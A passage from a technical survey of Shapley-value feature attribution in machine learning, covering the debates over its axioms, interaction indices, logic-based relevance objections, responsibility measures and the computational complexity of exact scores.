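The disputes so far have mostly been about the value function, which defines what a model predicts when only some of the features are present. Most methods then apply the Shapley formula and report one number per feature. Some critics object to this last step, arguing that numbers that add up to the prediction cannot describe a model whose features interact, even if the features are independent, so that the marginal and conditional value functions agree.

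Two small functions show the problem:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂,
g(x₁, x₂) = 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂.

The functions f and g both equal 3 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to f if x₂ is still 0, and 2 if x₂ is already 1. The same change adds 1.5 to g in either case.

| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Score of x₁ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Score of x₂ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fall in the output if x₁ returns to 0 and x₂ stays at 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
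| Rise in the output if x₁ goes from 0 to 1 and x₂ stays at 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The scores are the same, but changing x₁ affects the functions differently. For f, the score of 1.5 does not equal the effect of changing x₁ in either situation.

A score can mislead people about the effect of changing a feature, even if there is only one feature. Kumar and colleagues consider the function 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so x gets a score of +2. This output is the maximum, so a higher x would lower it, but the person might conclude from the positive score that a higher x would raise it.

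### The axioms with features as players

Defenders of Shapley scores usually start from the axioms. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) write in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* that the appeal of SHAP "lies precisely in this axiomatic grounding", because the properties an explanation should have are chosen first, and the way to compute it second. Critics reply that the axioms made sense for players who share a payoff, but that each axiom needs a new justification when the players are features.

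Efficiency is natural for players because they can spend what they receive and have no reason to leave part of it undivided. Features don't receive shares of a prediction, so for them efficiency only requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output and its reference value. This lets a reader check that nothing is missing. But one of the three units in f appears only when both features are 1, and efficiency forces us to include that unit in their individual scores.

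The symmetry axiom gives equal scores to two features that contribute the same to every coalition. Between players, this is a matter of fairness. Features can't be treated unfairly, so the justification is weaker, namely that we have no reason to distinguish between them. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies d independent features with mean 0. Every coalition except the full one is worth 0, so each feature gets f(x)/d whatever its value. With two features at 0.1 and 10, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5. The equal scores can be defended because the product needs both features, and replacing either with a random draw brings the expected output to 0. However, the scores don't show that one value is a hundred times the other.

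The dummy axiom is the least controversial. In the marginal version, it guarantees a score of 0 for a feature that the model ignores. But a feature that the model uses can also score 0. An example is x₁ in the function x₁x₂ − 0.5x₁ at (1, 1), again with a baseline of 0. Adding x₁ before x₂ changes the output by −0.5, and adding it after x₂ changes the output by +0.5. Its score is the average, 0, although setting x₁ alone to 0 would lower the output from 0.5 to 0.

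Kumar and colleagues direct most of their criticism at additivity. They quote a textbook in which Osborne and Rubinstein call this axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent" as the others, because the sum of two games has no clear meaning. For models, a sum of games corresponds to a sum of outputs. That sum is meaningful for a linear function or a forest that averages many trees, but there is no obvious reason to care about it when the model multiplies its features.

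To show what additivity contributes, Kumar and colleagues construct a rule without it, which gives dummies nothing and divides the total equally among the other features. For 100x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), each feature would get 50.5. This is useless for a linear model, so additivity matters there. But for the product of features with mean 0, the Shapley value gives the same equal shares as this rule. They conclude that Shapley scores are as uninformative for such models as the equal split is for linear ones.

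Rejecting the additivity axiom does not rule out the Shapley value, because Young's theorem derives the same rule without it. The theorem instead requires that a player's share depend only on that player's own marginal contributions, which is easier to justify for features. The equal split fails this requirement. If we change the function to 100x₁ + 50x₂, x₁ contributes the same as before, but its share rises from 50.5 to 75. Young's theorem still assumes efficiency and symmetry, however, and these two axioms are enough to force the equal division of the joint unit in f.

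The axioms also restrict explanations of models with several outputs. Biccari and colleagues prove that any rule that satisfies all four axioms must explain each output separately. They mention models that predict the biological age of several organs at once. A doctor might want an explanation that accounts for the links between heart and liver, but a rule that combined the outputs would violate at least one axiom. They take the theorem as a justification of current practice, but it could equally be a reason to give up an axiom when someone wants to understand the links between outputs.

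### Averages of unlike questions

Kumar and colleagues also object to averaging over coalitions. They draw on Tim Miller's finding that people explain an event by contrasting it with another that did not happen. Each marginal contribution is a contrast of this kind. In f, x₁ contributes 1 when x₂ is 0 and 2 when x₂ is 1. A person at (1, 1) who is thinking of changing x₁ needs the second number, but the average mixes it with the first, which applies to a situation the person is not in.

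The whole set of scores can also be read as a contrastive explanation of why the output is f(x) rather than the average. But the average may be an output that nobody would expect. If a classifier outputs 1 for 40% of people and 0 for the rest, no one gets 0.4. Comparing x with a single real case, as in the baseline version, avoids this problem. The scores still don't correspond to actions, because each score averages the effect of changing one input to its reference value with the effects of the same change when other inputs are already at their reference values.

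People are also selective about which contrasts matter. Kumar and colleagues borrow the philosopher Peter Lipton's example of a beetle that grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. Suppose a beetle has both. Lipton thinks the temperature is the better explanation, because the beetle would have normal wings at another temperature but would still have long wings if it lacked one of the mutations. With a baseline of another temperature and no mutations, the Shapley scores are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. This ranking agrees with Lipton, so the example is less damaging than Kumar and colleagues suggest. Their remaining objection is that the scores don't show the reason for the ranking, which is that the temperature is necessary and neither mutation is.

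Defenders can reply that any summary loses information and that this one loses as little as possible. Suppose we look for one number per feature such that the numbers in each coalition S add up to roughly v(S). The Shapley values are the solution that minimises the weighted squared error, if we require the sum to be exact for the empty and full coalitions and give every other S a weight proportional to

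(n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. For g, the fit is perfect. For f, the scores of 1.5 overstate the worth of {1} and of {2} by 0.5 each. On this interpretation a score is a coefficient in an approximation, and whether it is useful depends on how good the approximation is. The scores alone don't show that.

### Scores for interactions

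One remedy is to keep the game but report interactions separately. For two features i and j and a coalition T that contains neither, the interaction is

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

This quantity is positive if each feature adds more when the other is present. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, averages it over all T with the weights |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!. In the opening example, the index is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1 for f and 0 for g, so it distinguishes the two functions. But if we report it next to the ordinary scores, we count the joint unit twice, and the numbers for f add up to 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4 when the output is 3.

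Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, explain why repairing this is harder than it looks. The four axioms extend naturally to interactions, but they no longer determine a unique rule. Every proposal therefore needs something extra:

- The Shapley interaction index gives up efficiency and adds a condition that derives the scores of larger groups from those of smaller ones.
- The Shapley–Taylor index keeps efficiency. If it reports groups of up to two features, the score of a single feature is what it adds to the empty coalition, and the pairs receive everything else.
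- Faith-Shap extends the approximation described above. It gives a number to every group up to a chosen size and looks for the numbers that best reproduce v(S), with the same weights as before.

For f, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap both give 1 to each feature and 1 to the pair. They can disagree when there are more features than the explanation has room for. Tsai and colleagues imagine a task that needs at least two people. Each member of a team of two or more adds 1 unit, and every pair of members costs p units because they may not cooperate. A team of 11 with p = 0.1 therefore produces 11 − 5.5 = 5.5. The scores for single people and pairs are:

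| Index | Each person | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value with the Shapley interaction index | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |

The three indices differ even in the sign of the interaction. Tsai and colleagues expect about 1 for each person and −0.1 for each pair, and Faith-Shap comes closest. If p is 0.2, the full team produces 0 and Shapley–Taylor gives 0 to every person and every pair, although a team of five would produce 3 units. The comparison favours Faith-Shap as a summary of teams of all sizes, but Faith-Shap is less accurate for a single person, who gets 0.95 despite producing nothing alone. Interaction scores lack the uniqueness that made the Shapley value attractive, so users have to choose an index as well as a value function.

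Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, connect these scores to a familiar class of models. A generalised additive model, or GAM, is a sum of functions of single features, such as a curve for age plus a curve for income. An extended GAM also has terms for pairs or larger groups. Bordt and von Luxburg show that the usual value functions split any function into such terms, with one term f_S for every set S of features, much like the pieces of the Hoeffding–Sobol decomposition. The Shapley value again divides each term equally among its members:

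φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ × (the pair terms that contain i) + ⅓ × (the triple terms that contain i) + …

In the opening example, this is 1 + ½ = 1.5 for f and 1.5 + 0 for g. Terms with opposite signs can cancel, so a feature can score 0 and still matter.

Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which give a separate score to every group of up to n features and still add up to the prediction. With n = 1, they are the ordinary Shapley values. With n = 2, each feature's score is its ordinary Shapley value minus half the interaction index of every pair it belongs to, which gives 1, 1 and 1 for f. When n equals the number of features, they are the complete decomposition.

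The same work also gives a strong defence of ordinary Shapley scores. If the model is a GAM without interactions, the marginal scores recover its curves exactly, even when the features are correlated and the curves are very nonlinear. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this by training a GAM on US census data and explaining it with KernelSHAP. The estimated scores for one feature lay almost exactly on the model's curve. One score per feature is therefore the right form for these models. For models with interactions among up to n features, n-Shapley values give the same exact recovery.

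The price is the number of scores:

| Number of features | Single features | Groups of up to two | Groups of up to three | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 175 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,350 | 1,048,575 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 166,750 | about 10³⁰ |

Nobody can read thousands of scores for one prediction, so the approach helps most when a few small groups account for nearly all the interaction, which is not the case for some standard models. On four small data sets, Bordt and von Luxburg estimated the average size of the groups the decomposition needs. This size varied widely for boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. The nearest-neighbour classifier needed very large groups, although it was often less accurate than a GAM without interactions.

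A simpler way to explain a nearest-neighbour classifier is to show the few past cases that determined its prediction. Bordt and von Luxburg mention this to argue that a model with many interactions need not be hard to explain. The example also supports the critics, because the difficulty here comes from insisting on a score for each feature.

Interactions among many features are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested a checkerboard pattern in several dimensions, where the only true term involves all the relevant features. Enough samples gave precise estimates for three features, but for seven they could only detect the interaction, not measure it precisely, even with a million samples to estimate each coalition's worth. Small samples produced false effects for smaller groups of features, so a chart of interactions can show structure that the model doesn't have.

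### Minimal sufficient sets

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang object to Shapley scores on logical grounds. They ask which features are enough to guarantee a prediction. A set of features is sufficient if every input that agrees with x on these features gets the same output as x. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient. For example, if a bank rejects everyone with a recent default, the default alone is a minimal sufficient set for an applicant who has one. Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

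*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) first pointed out that Shapley scores can conflict with this definition. Irrelevant features can get nonzero scores, relevant features can get 0, and both can happen for the same prediction. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with four binary features. Their decision tree outputs 1 if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. Otherwise it outputs 0.

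Take the input (0, 0, 0, 0), for which the output is 0. As long as x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all 0, the output is 0 whatever x₁ is, so these three features are sufficient. They are also all needed, because changing any one of them to 1 changes the output. This is the only minimal sufficient set, so x₁ is irrelevant. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the scores are:

| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley score |
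|---|---|---|
| x₁ | no | 0.172 |
| x₂ | yes | −0.120 |
| x₃ | yes | −0.120 |
| x₄ | yes | −0.120 |

The irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value. The features are independent, so switching from the marginal to the conditional version would not help. The baseline version has the same problem. With a baseline of (1, 1, 1, 1), x₁ gets 1/4 and each of the others gets −1/12.

The score is positive because the output is 1 for 3 of the 16 inputs, and all three have x₁ = 0. Learning that x₁ is 0 therefore doubles the chance of an output of 1, from 3/16 to 3/8. The score correctly reflects that x₁ = 0 counts against the output of 0. Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate a defense based on the score's sign and reject it, because x₁ plays no part in setting the output to 0 or in changing it. A defender can accept this and still maintain that x₁ matters, since if x₁ were 1, changing the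 other features could not change the output.

The example is a stronger objection to the common practice of ranking features by the absolute value of their scores and looking at the top few. Here, the top-ranked feature is the only one that cannot change the decision, either alone or as a necessary part of a combination.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four features. In 99.7% of them, at least one input gave an irrelevant feature a nonzero score. In 61.7%, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature had the highest score. A function is included in these percentages even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. Of the roughly one million pairs of a function and an input, at most a tenth had an irrelevant feature that outscored a relevant one. The conflict is therefore not rare among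 these functions, but most of them are arbitrary tables that no one would train a model to reproduce, so the counts don't measure how often it occurs in practice. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of Boolean features.

One reply is that relevance and Shapley scores measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that it would be mystifying if scores like these had a meaning that did not mislead people. It also quotes the promise of Štrumbelj and Kononenko that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of 0. "No influence" can mean two things here. In the four-feature example, x₁ has no influence on the output as long as the other features stay at 0, but the function does depend on it. The dummy axiom covers only features that contribute nothing to any coalition, so the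 example does not refute the axiom, but it does refute the promise as most users probably understand it.

### Corrected SHAP scores

The same group of researchers later concluded that the Shapley value itself was not at fault. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, keep the formula and replace the value function with

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

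*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the idea to the voting games of Shapley and Shubik. A sufficient set is like a coalition with enough votes to pass a motion. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's new score is 0 if and only if the feature is irrelevant. In the four-feature example, x₁ gets 0 and each of the others gets 1/3. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) develops related scores, some using the Banzhaf index, which weights all coalitions equally.

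The new scores no longer depend on the numbers that stand for the classes. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of the problem this solves. A classifier with three features outputs class 1 whenever x₁ is 1, and class 0, 4 or 7 otherwise. For an input with x₁ = 1, the usual scores are 0 for x₁, 0.08 for x₂ and −0.5 for x₃, although x₁ alone guarantees the prediction. If the classes are only names, these scores are meaningless, because renumbering class 7 as 70 would change them.

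A less drastic fix for this example is to explain whether the output is class 1, instead of explaining the class number. Whether the output is class 1 depends only on x₁, so x₁ gets all the credit. The 2025 paper builds a modified SHAP tool on this idea and tests it on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total. The original tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the modified tool never did. But the modified tool isn't guaranteed to avoid this error. For a classifier that only outputs 0 or 1, it keeps the old scores or reverses their signs, so x₁ still has the largest score in the four-feature example.

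The corrected scores have a guarantee but omit other information. They are never negative and always add up to 1, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much. The scores also don't distinguish f from g if the features can only be 0 or 1. Both functions output 3 only at (1, 1), so both features are needed and each gets 1/2. Both features are also needed for 100x₁ + x₂, so each gets 1/2 again, although the usual scores are 100 and 1.

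For numerical outputs, an analyst can avoid this last result by ignoring small changes, but the scores then depend on how small is small enough. Létoffé and colleagues use a regression tree that outputs 1 whenever x₁ is 1. If x₁ is 0, it outputs 3/2 when x₂ is 1 and −1/2 when x₂ is 0. At (1, 1), the usual scores are 0 and 1/4. If every change counts, the corrected scores are 1 and 0. If changes of up to 0.5 do not count, x₂ = 1 is also sufficient and the corrected scores are 1/2 each. (The 2025 paper names a tolerance of 0.5 for this tree but treats 3/2 as a different output from 1.)

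Computation is a further difficulty. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers, so no efficient algorithm for it is known or expected. Any measure that gives 0 to exactly the irrelevant features is at least as hard to compute, because its value shows whether a feature is relevant.

The corrected scores suit someone who wants to know which features guarantee a decision, but the minimal sufficient sets are more informative. The set {x₂, x₃, x₄} shows that the three features are enough together, while three scores of 1/3 could also mean that each feature is enough alone.

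### Degree of responsibility

The requirement that scores add up is not the only way to measure a contribution to an outcome. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the intuition that each voter is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 victory. They measure how far a voter is from being decisive. Let k be the smallest number of other votes that would have to change so that the result stays the same but this voter could reverse it. The voter's degree of responsibility is

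1 / (k + 1).

In the 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters could reverse the result by changing sides, so k is 0 and each one's responsibility is 1. In the 11–0 vote, five others would have to change sides before any one voter could reverse the result, so k is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

We can compare this with the Shapley value by using a baseline in which everyone votes no. A coalition is worth 1 if its members' actual votes are enough for a majority when everyone else votes no. In the 11–0 vote, all the voters are interchangeable, so each gets 1/11. In the 6–5 vote, the five who voted no add nothing, and the other six get 1/6 each. The last row uses a larger election from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014).

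| Vote | Responsibility of each winning voter | Total responsibility | Shapley share of each winning voter | Total of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 11/6 | 1/11 | 1 |
| 1001–0 | 1/501 | about 2 | 1/1001 | 1 |

A winning voter's responsibility is six times as large in the close vote as in the unanimous one, while the Shapley share is less than twice as large. The share has to be divided among everyone who voted yes, so it can't reflect that all six winning voters in the 6–5 vote were fully decisive. Responsibility can, because one voter's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. This is an advantage if we want to know whether a particular vote mattered, but to divide a reward or a bill we need numbers with a fixed total.

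The same measure gives sensible answers in the earlier examples. For the beetle with both mutations, the temperature has a responsibility of 1 and each mutation has 1/2, which expresses Lipton's distinction more directly than the Shapley values of 2/3 and 1/6. In the four-feature classifier, x₂, x₃ and x₄ each have a responsibility of 1, while x₁ has 0 because no change to the other features could make the output depend on x₁ = 0 in the way the measure requires. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) adds that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility.

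Chockler and Halpern do use an average, but they average over what a person does not know, whereas a Shapley score averages over coalitions even when all the facts are known. Suppose one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet and none of them knows who. The one with the bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, which is each marksman's expected responsibility given what he knows.

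As a feature score, responsibility applies only to events that either happen or don't, such as a rejected application, and it doesn't measure the size of an effect. If both features can only be 0 or 1, each has a responsibility of 1 for the output being 3, in both f and g. Responsibility also counts changes regardless of how likely they are, so five improbable changes count the same as five ordinary ones.

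## When exact Shapley scores can be computed

To compute a Shapley score directly from its definition, we need to know what the feature adds to every coalition of the other features. With n features there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such coalitions, or more than 500 million for n = 30. The worth of each coalition may itself be an average over many inputs. For example, 20 absent yes-or-no features can be filled in about a million ways.

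A quantity with a long formula can still be easy to compute, because there may be a shortcut. The sum of the first billion whole numbers has a billion terms, but we can find it with one multiplication and one division. Similarly, the marginal score for a linear function simplifies to βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), however many coalitions there are.

Researchers argue that a task has no shortcut by showing that it is at least as hard as a well-known difficult problem. A task is polynomial if it can be solved in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. It is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has a solution, and #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions. Nobody knows a polynomial algorithm for either problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

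### From expected values to scores

If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional versions of the scores are equal. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that computing the scores is then as hard as computing the model's expected value E[f(X)], apart from a polynomial amount of extra work.

One direction follows from the efficiency axiom. The scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], so anyone who has all the scores can find E[f(X)] by running the model once on x and subtracting the sum of the scores from the output.

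The other direction is more surprising, because the expected value is the worth of only one coalition, the empty one. The proof accounts for the other coalitions by changing the probabilities of the features. Suppose every feature is 0 or 1, the input to explain has a 1 everywhere, and pⱼ is the probability that Xⱼ is 1. The weight of a coalition in the Shapley formula depends only on its size, so we only need to know cₖ, the sum of v(S) over all coalitions of size k.

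Now choose a number z ≥ 0 and tilt every feature towards 1 by replacing pⱼ with

(pⱼ + z) / (1 + z).

We can generate the tilted features by tossing a coin for each one, with probability z/(1 + z) of heads. On heads we set the feature to 1, and on tails we draw it as usual. The features that land on heads form a random coalition, and any particular coalition of size k comes up with probability zᵏ/(1 + z)ⁿ. The expected output, given that coalition S came up, is v(S). If E_z is the average under the tilted probabilities, then

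(1 + z)ⁿ E_z[f(X)] = c₀ + c₁z + c₂z² + … + cₙzⁿ.

The right-hand side is a polynomial in z, and its coefficients are the sums we want. Since n + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree n, we can compute the expected output for n + 1 values of z and solve a system of linear equations for the coefficients.

Take the function "x₁ and x₂", which is 1 if both features are 1, and let both probabilities be one half. The empty coalition is worth 1/4, each single feature is worth 1/2, and the full coalition is worth 1. The sums by size are therefore 1/4, 1 and 1, and the polynomial is 1/4 + z + z² = (1/2 + z)². Someone who could only compute expected values would find the same sums from three of them:

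| z | Tilted probability of a 1 | Expected output | Expected output × (1 + z)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 9/16 | 9/4 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 25/36 | 25/4 |

The first row gives c₀ = 1/4. The other two rows then give c₁ + c₂ = 2 and 2c₁ + 4c₂ = 6, so c₁ and c₂ are both 1.

To compute one feature's score, we apply the method twice to the remaining features, once with the feature set to 1 and once with it drawn at random. For each coalition size, the difference between the two sums is the total the feature adds to coalitions of that size. In the example, x₁ gets 3/8, the score we found earlier for the product of two fair bits. Each score requires 2n expected values, or 60 for a model with 30 features.

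The argument also works for features with more than two values if heads means that a feature keeps its value in x. *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado, 2025) gives the proof in this more general form.

### Models that are easy or hard to average

With independent features, we therefore only need to be able to average the model efficiently. For a linear regression, we insert the mean of each feature into the equation. In a decision tree, every input reaches exactly one leaf, so the expected output is the sum of the leaves' values, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that leaf. If an ensemble adds or averages its trees' outputs, we add or average their expected values in the same way. We can therefore compute exact Shapley scores in polynomial time for all these models.

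Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, describe more precisely what makes a logical model easy. They study circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with two properties:

- Decomposable: the inputs of an AND gate depend on different features, so we can multiply their probabilities.
- Deterministic: the inputs of an OR gate are never true at the same time, so we can add their probabilities.

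Arenas and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for circuits with both properties, which include decision trees with yes-or-no features and outputs. They also prove that computing the scores becomes #P-hard if we drop either property. For example, with fair bits, each half of the formula "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₂ and x₃)" is true with probability 1/4, but the whole formula is true with probability 3/8, not 1/2, because both halves can be true together. Correcting for this overlap is easy with two terms, but nobody knows an efficient way to do it with hundreds.

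Logistic regression is a more surprising hard case, since it only applies the logistic function to a weighted sum. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing its average predicted probability is #P-hard even if every feature is a fair coin toss. They prove this by relating it to the problem of counting the ways to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums.

For example, suppose three yes-or-no features have weights 1, 2 and 3. Of the eight possible inputs, five have a weighted sum of at least 3 and three have a sum of at least 4, so two have a sum of exactly 3. These two inputs correspond to the groups {3} and {1, 2}, the two halves of the only equal split. If we multiply the weights by a large constant, the logistic function becomes almost a step from 0 to 1, so we can use its average to count the inputs above a threshold. Two such averages are therefore enough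 to count the equal splits.

The difficulty of computing exact Shapley scores depends on the scale of the output. The log-odds of a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so the linear formula can be used to explain them. However, the resulting scores measure each feature's contribution to the log-odds rather than to the probability, and the same change in log-odds can be a large or a small change in probability.

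A neural network with logistic units can consist of a single such unit, so exact scores for these networks are #P-hard too.

### Dependent features

When features are dependent, conditional scores can be hard to compute even for a model whose average output is trivial to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues show this with naive Bayes data, in which one feature influences all the others, and the others are independent once we know it. For example, the features could be a disease and its symptoms. If the model outputs 1 when the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, it is NP-hard to decide whether the conditional score of the disease exceeds a given number.

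The worth of each coalition is easy to compute here, because Bayes' rule gives the probability of the disease for any set of known symptoms, but summing over the coalitions is hard. Each known symptom shifts the log-odds of the disease by a fixed amount, so v(S) is a logistic function of which symptoms are in S, and averaging it over coalitions is much like averaging a logistic regression. In the marginal version, the disease gets all the credit and each symptom gets a score of 0.

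Restricting the orders of arrival can remove this difficulty. In *Beyond Shapley*, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola study asymmetric Shapley values for naive Bayes data, where the disease must arrive before its symptoms. This order assumes that the disease causes the symptoms. Once we know whether the patient has the disease, the symptoms are independent. The asymmetric scores can therefore be computed in polynomial time for exactly those classes of models whose ordinary scores can be computed in polynomial time when the features are independent. For other tree-shaped causal graphs, the three researchers group the orders that place the same features ahead of the one they are scoring, but the number of groups can still grow exponentially.

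Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that conditional scores are also #P-hard when the distribution is the rows of a data set, again even for a model that outputs one of its features. This holds even though we can average any model over the rows in a single pass. No correction to TreeSHAP could therefore make it compute these scores exactly in polynomial time, unless #P-hard problems are easier than almost everyone believes. Marginal scores are easier because they are averages of baseline scores, one for each row, so we can compute them in polynomial time whenever we can do so for the baseline scores.

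*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* compares the versions across models and distributions. One of the distributions is the hidden Markov model, in which the features form a sequence and each depends on a hidden state that changes from step to step. Independent features and the rows of a data set are special cases of this model. The table gives the results for local scores. "Hard" means that a polynomial-time algorithm would contradict a standard conjecture, such as P ≠ NP.

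| Model | Baseline | Marginal, all three distributions | Conditional, independent features | Conditional, rows of a data set | Conditional, hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | hard | hard |
| Decision trees | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | hard | hard |
| Tree ensembles for regression | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | hard | hard |
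| Tree ensembles that classify by vote | hard | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| Networks with logistic units | hard | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| Recurrent networks with ReLU units | hard | hard | hard | not listed | hard |

(The result for conditional scores of logistic networks on a data set comes from Van den Broeck and colleagues.)

In the first three rows, exact scores are feasible for the marginal version but not for the conditional one. This makes the marginal version more practical, but not necessarily the right one for the user's question. Someone who needs conditional scores may have to accept approximate ones.

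### Hardness with a fixed baseline

The baseline version needs no averages, since computing v(S) takes a single run of the model. The sum over coalitions can still be hard to compute, as the lower rows of the table show.

For neural networks, the proof uses voting games like the parliament in the first section, whose one-seat parties were dummies. In a large parliament, deciding whether a party is a dummy is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. A small network can compute whether a motion passes, using the parties' seats as weights. If every party votes yes in the input and no in the baseline, a party's baseline Shapley value is its power in the parliament, which is positive unless the party is a dummy. Logistic units only approximate a step, so with them the score has to exceed a small threshold instead of 0. Any fast method for computing the scores could therefore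 be used to find dummies quickly.

The proof for voting trees starts from a list of m conditions on yes-or-no features, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". Deciding whether any input meets all of them is NP-hard. We add one extra feature and, for each condition, build a tree that votes 1 only if the condition holds and the extra feature is 1. We then add m − 1 trees that always vote 0, so the ensemble outputs 1 only if the first m trees all vote 1. With an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros, each coalition of the original features corresponds to one way of filling in their values. Adding the extra feature to a coalition changes the output from 0 to 1 if those values meet every condition, and otherwise leaves it at 0. The extra feature's Shapley score is therefore positive exactly when some input meets every condition.

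The same trees would cause no difficulty if the ensemble averaged their outputs, because by additivity each feature's score would then be the average of its scores in the individual trees. This no longer holds when the ensemble counts votes and reports only the winner.

### Width and depth in neural networks

Exact scores are hard to compute for neural networks in general. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, study which properties of the networks cause this difficulty for the marginal version. A model with n yes-or-no features can be written as a table of 2ⁿ outputs, and a tensor network stores such a table as a set of smaller, connected tables. Computing exact scores is #P-hard for tensor networks in general, but it takes polynomial time for tensor trains, in which the small tables form a single chain and we can compute an output by multiplying one matrix per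 feature.

The work for tensor trains can also be split among polynomially many processors, so that the time grows only as the square of the logarithm of the problem's size. Marzouk and colleagues extend this result to linear models, decision trees, tree ensembles and linear recurrent networks by translating them into tensor trains. The data distribution can be any tensor train, which allows more kinds of dependence than a hidden Markov model does.

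They then apply the method to binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations can only be −1 or +1. A neuron in such a network counts how many of its inputs agree with its weights, and outputs +1 if the count reaches a threshold R. Marzouk and colleagues find that:

- Exact scores are hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.
- If we limit the width, meaning the number of neurons in a layer, the scores are polynomial for any depth, but the power of the polynomial can grow with the width.
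- If we limit both the width and the thresholds, the power no longer grows.

Depth doesn't matter much because one wide layer can check a long list of logical conditions at once and a second layer can combine the results. Width matters because the computation needed to translate a network into a tensor train grows like R^W, where W is the width. With thresholds of 10, R^W is 1,000 for a width of 3 and 10 billion for a width of 10. The result therefore helps with very narrow networks, but not with typical ones, whose layers have hundreds of neurons. It also depends on the coarse weights, because a single logistic neuron has a width of 1 but is a logistic regression, for which exact Shapley scores are already hard to compute.

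One way around these limits is to explain an approximation of the model. Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, fit a tensor network to the model's behaviour around the input and compute the scores from the network. The scores match a full enumeration for the fitted network, so their error relative to the original model depends on how well the network fits. They report speedups of 25 to 1,000 times over KernelSHAP-IQ, a method for interaction scores, at comparable accuracy.

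### Additive models and precise weights

Generalised additive models without interactions look like an easy case. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, show that this is only partly true. If the features are independent and the output is a number, the score of feature i is

βᵢ(fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)]),

where fᵢ is the feature's function and βᵢ is its weight. The only problem is to average fᵢ. We can do so if the feature has a short list of possible values, or if fᵢ is a spline, a curve made of simple polynomial pieces. But if fᵢ is a neural network or an ensemble of boosted trees, and its input can be any number in a large range, even this average over one feature is #P-hard.

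If the model classifies by checking whether the sum exceeds a threshold, computing exact scores is #P-hard in all these cases, except when each feature has few possible values and the weights are coarse. Many combinations of features then have the same sum, so we can add the features one at a time and track only the probability of each sum. Bassan and colleagues therefore suggest rounding the weights to make exact scores feasible to compute.

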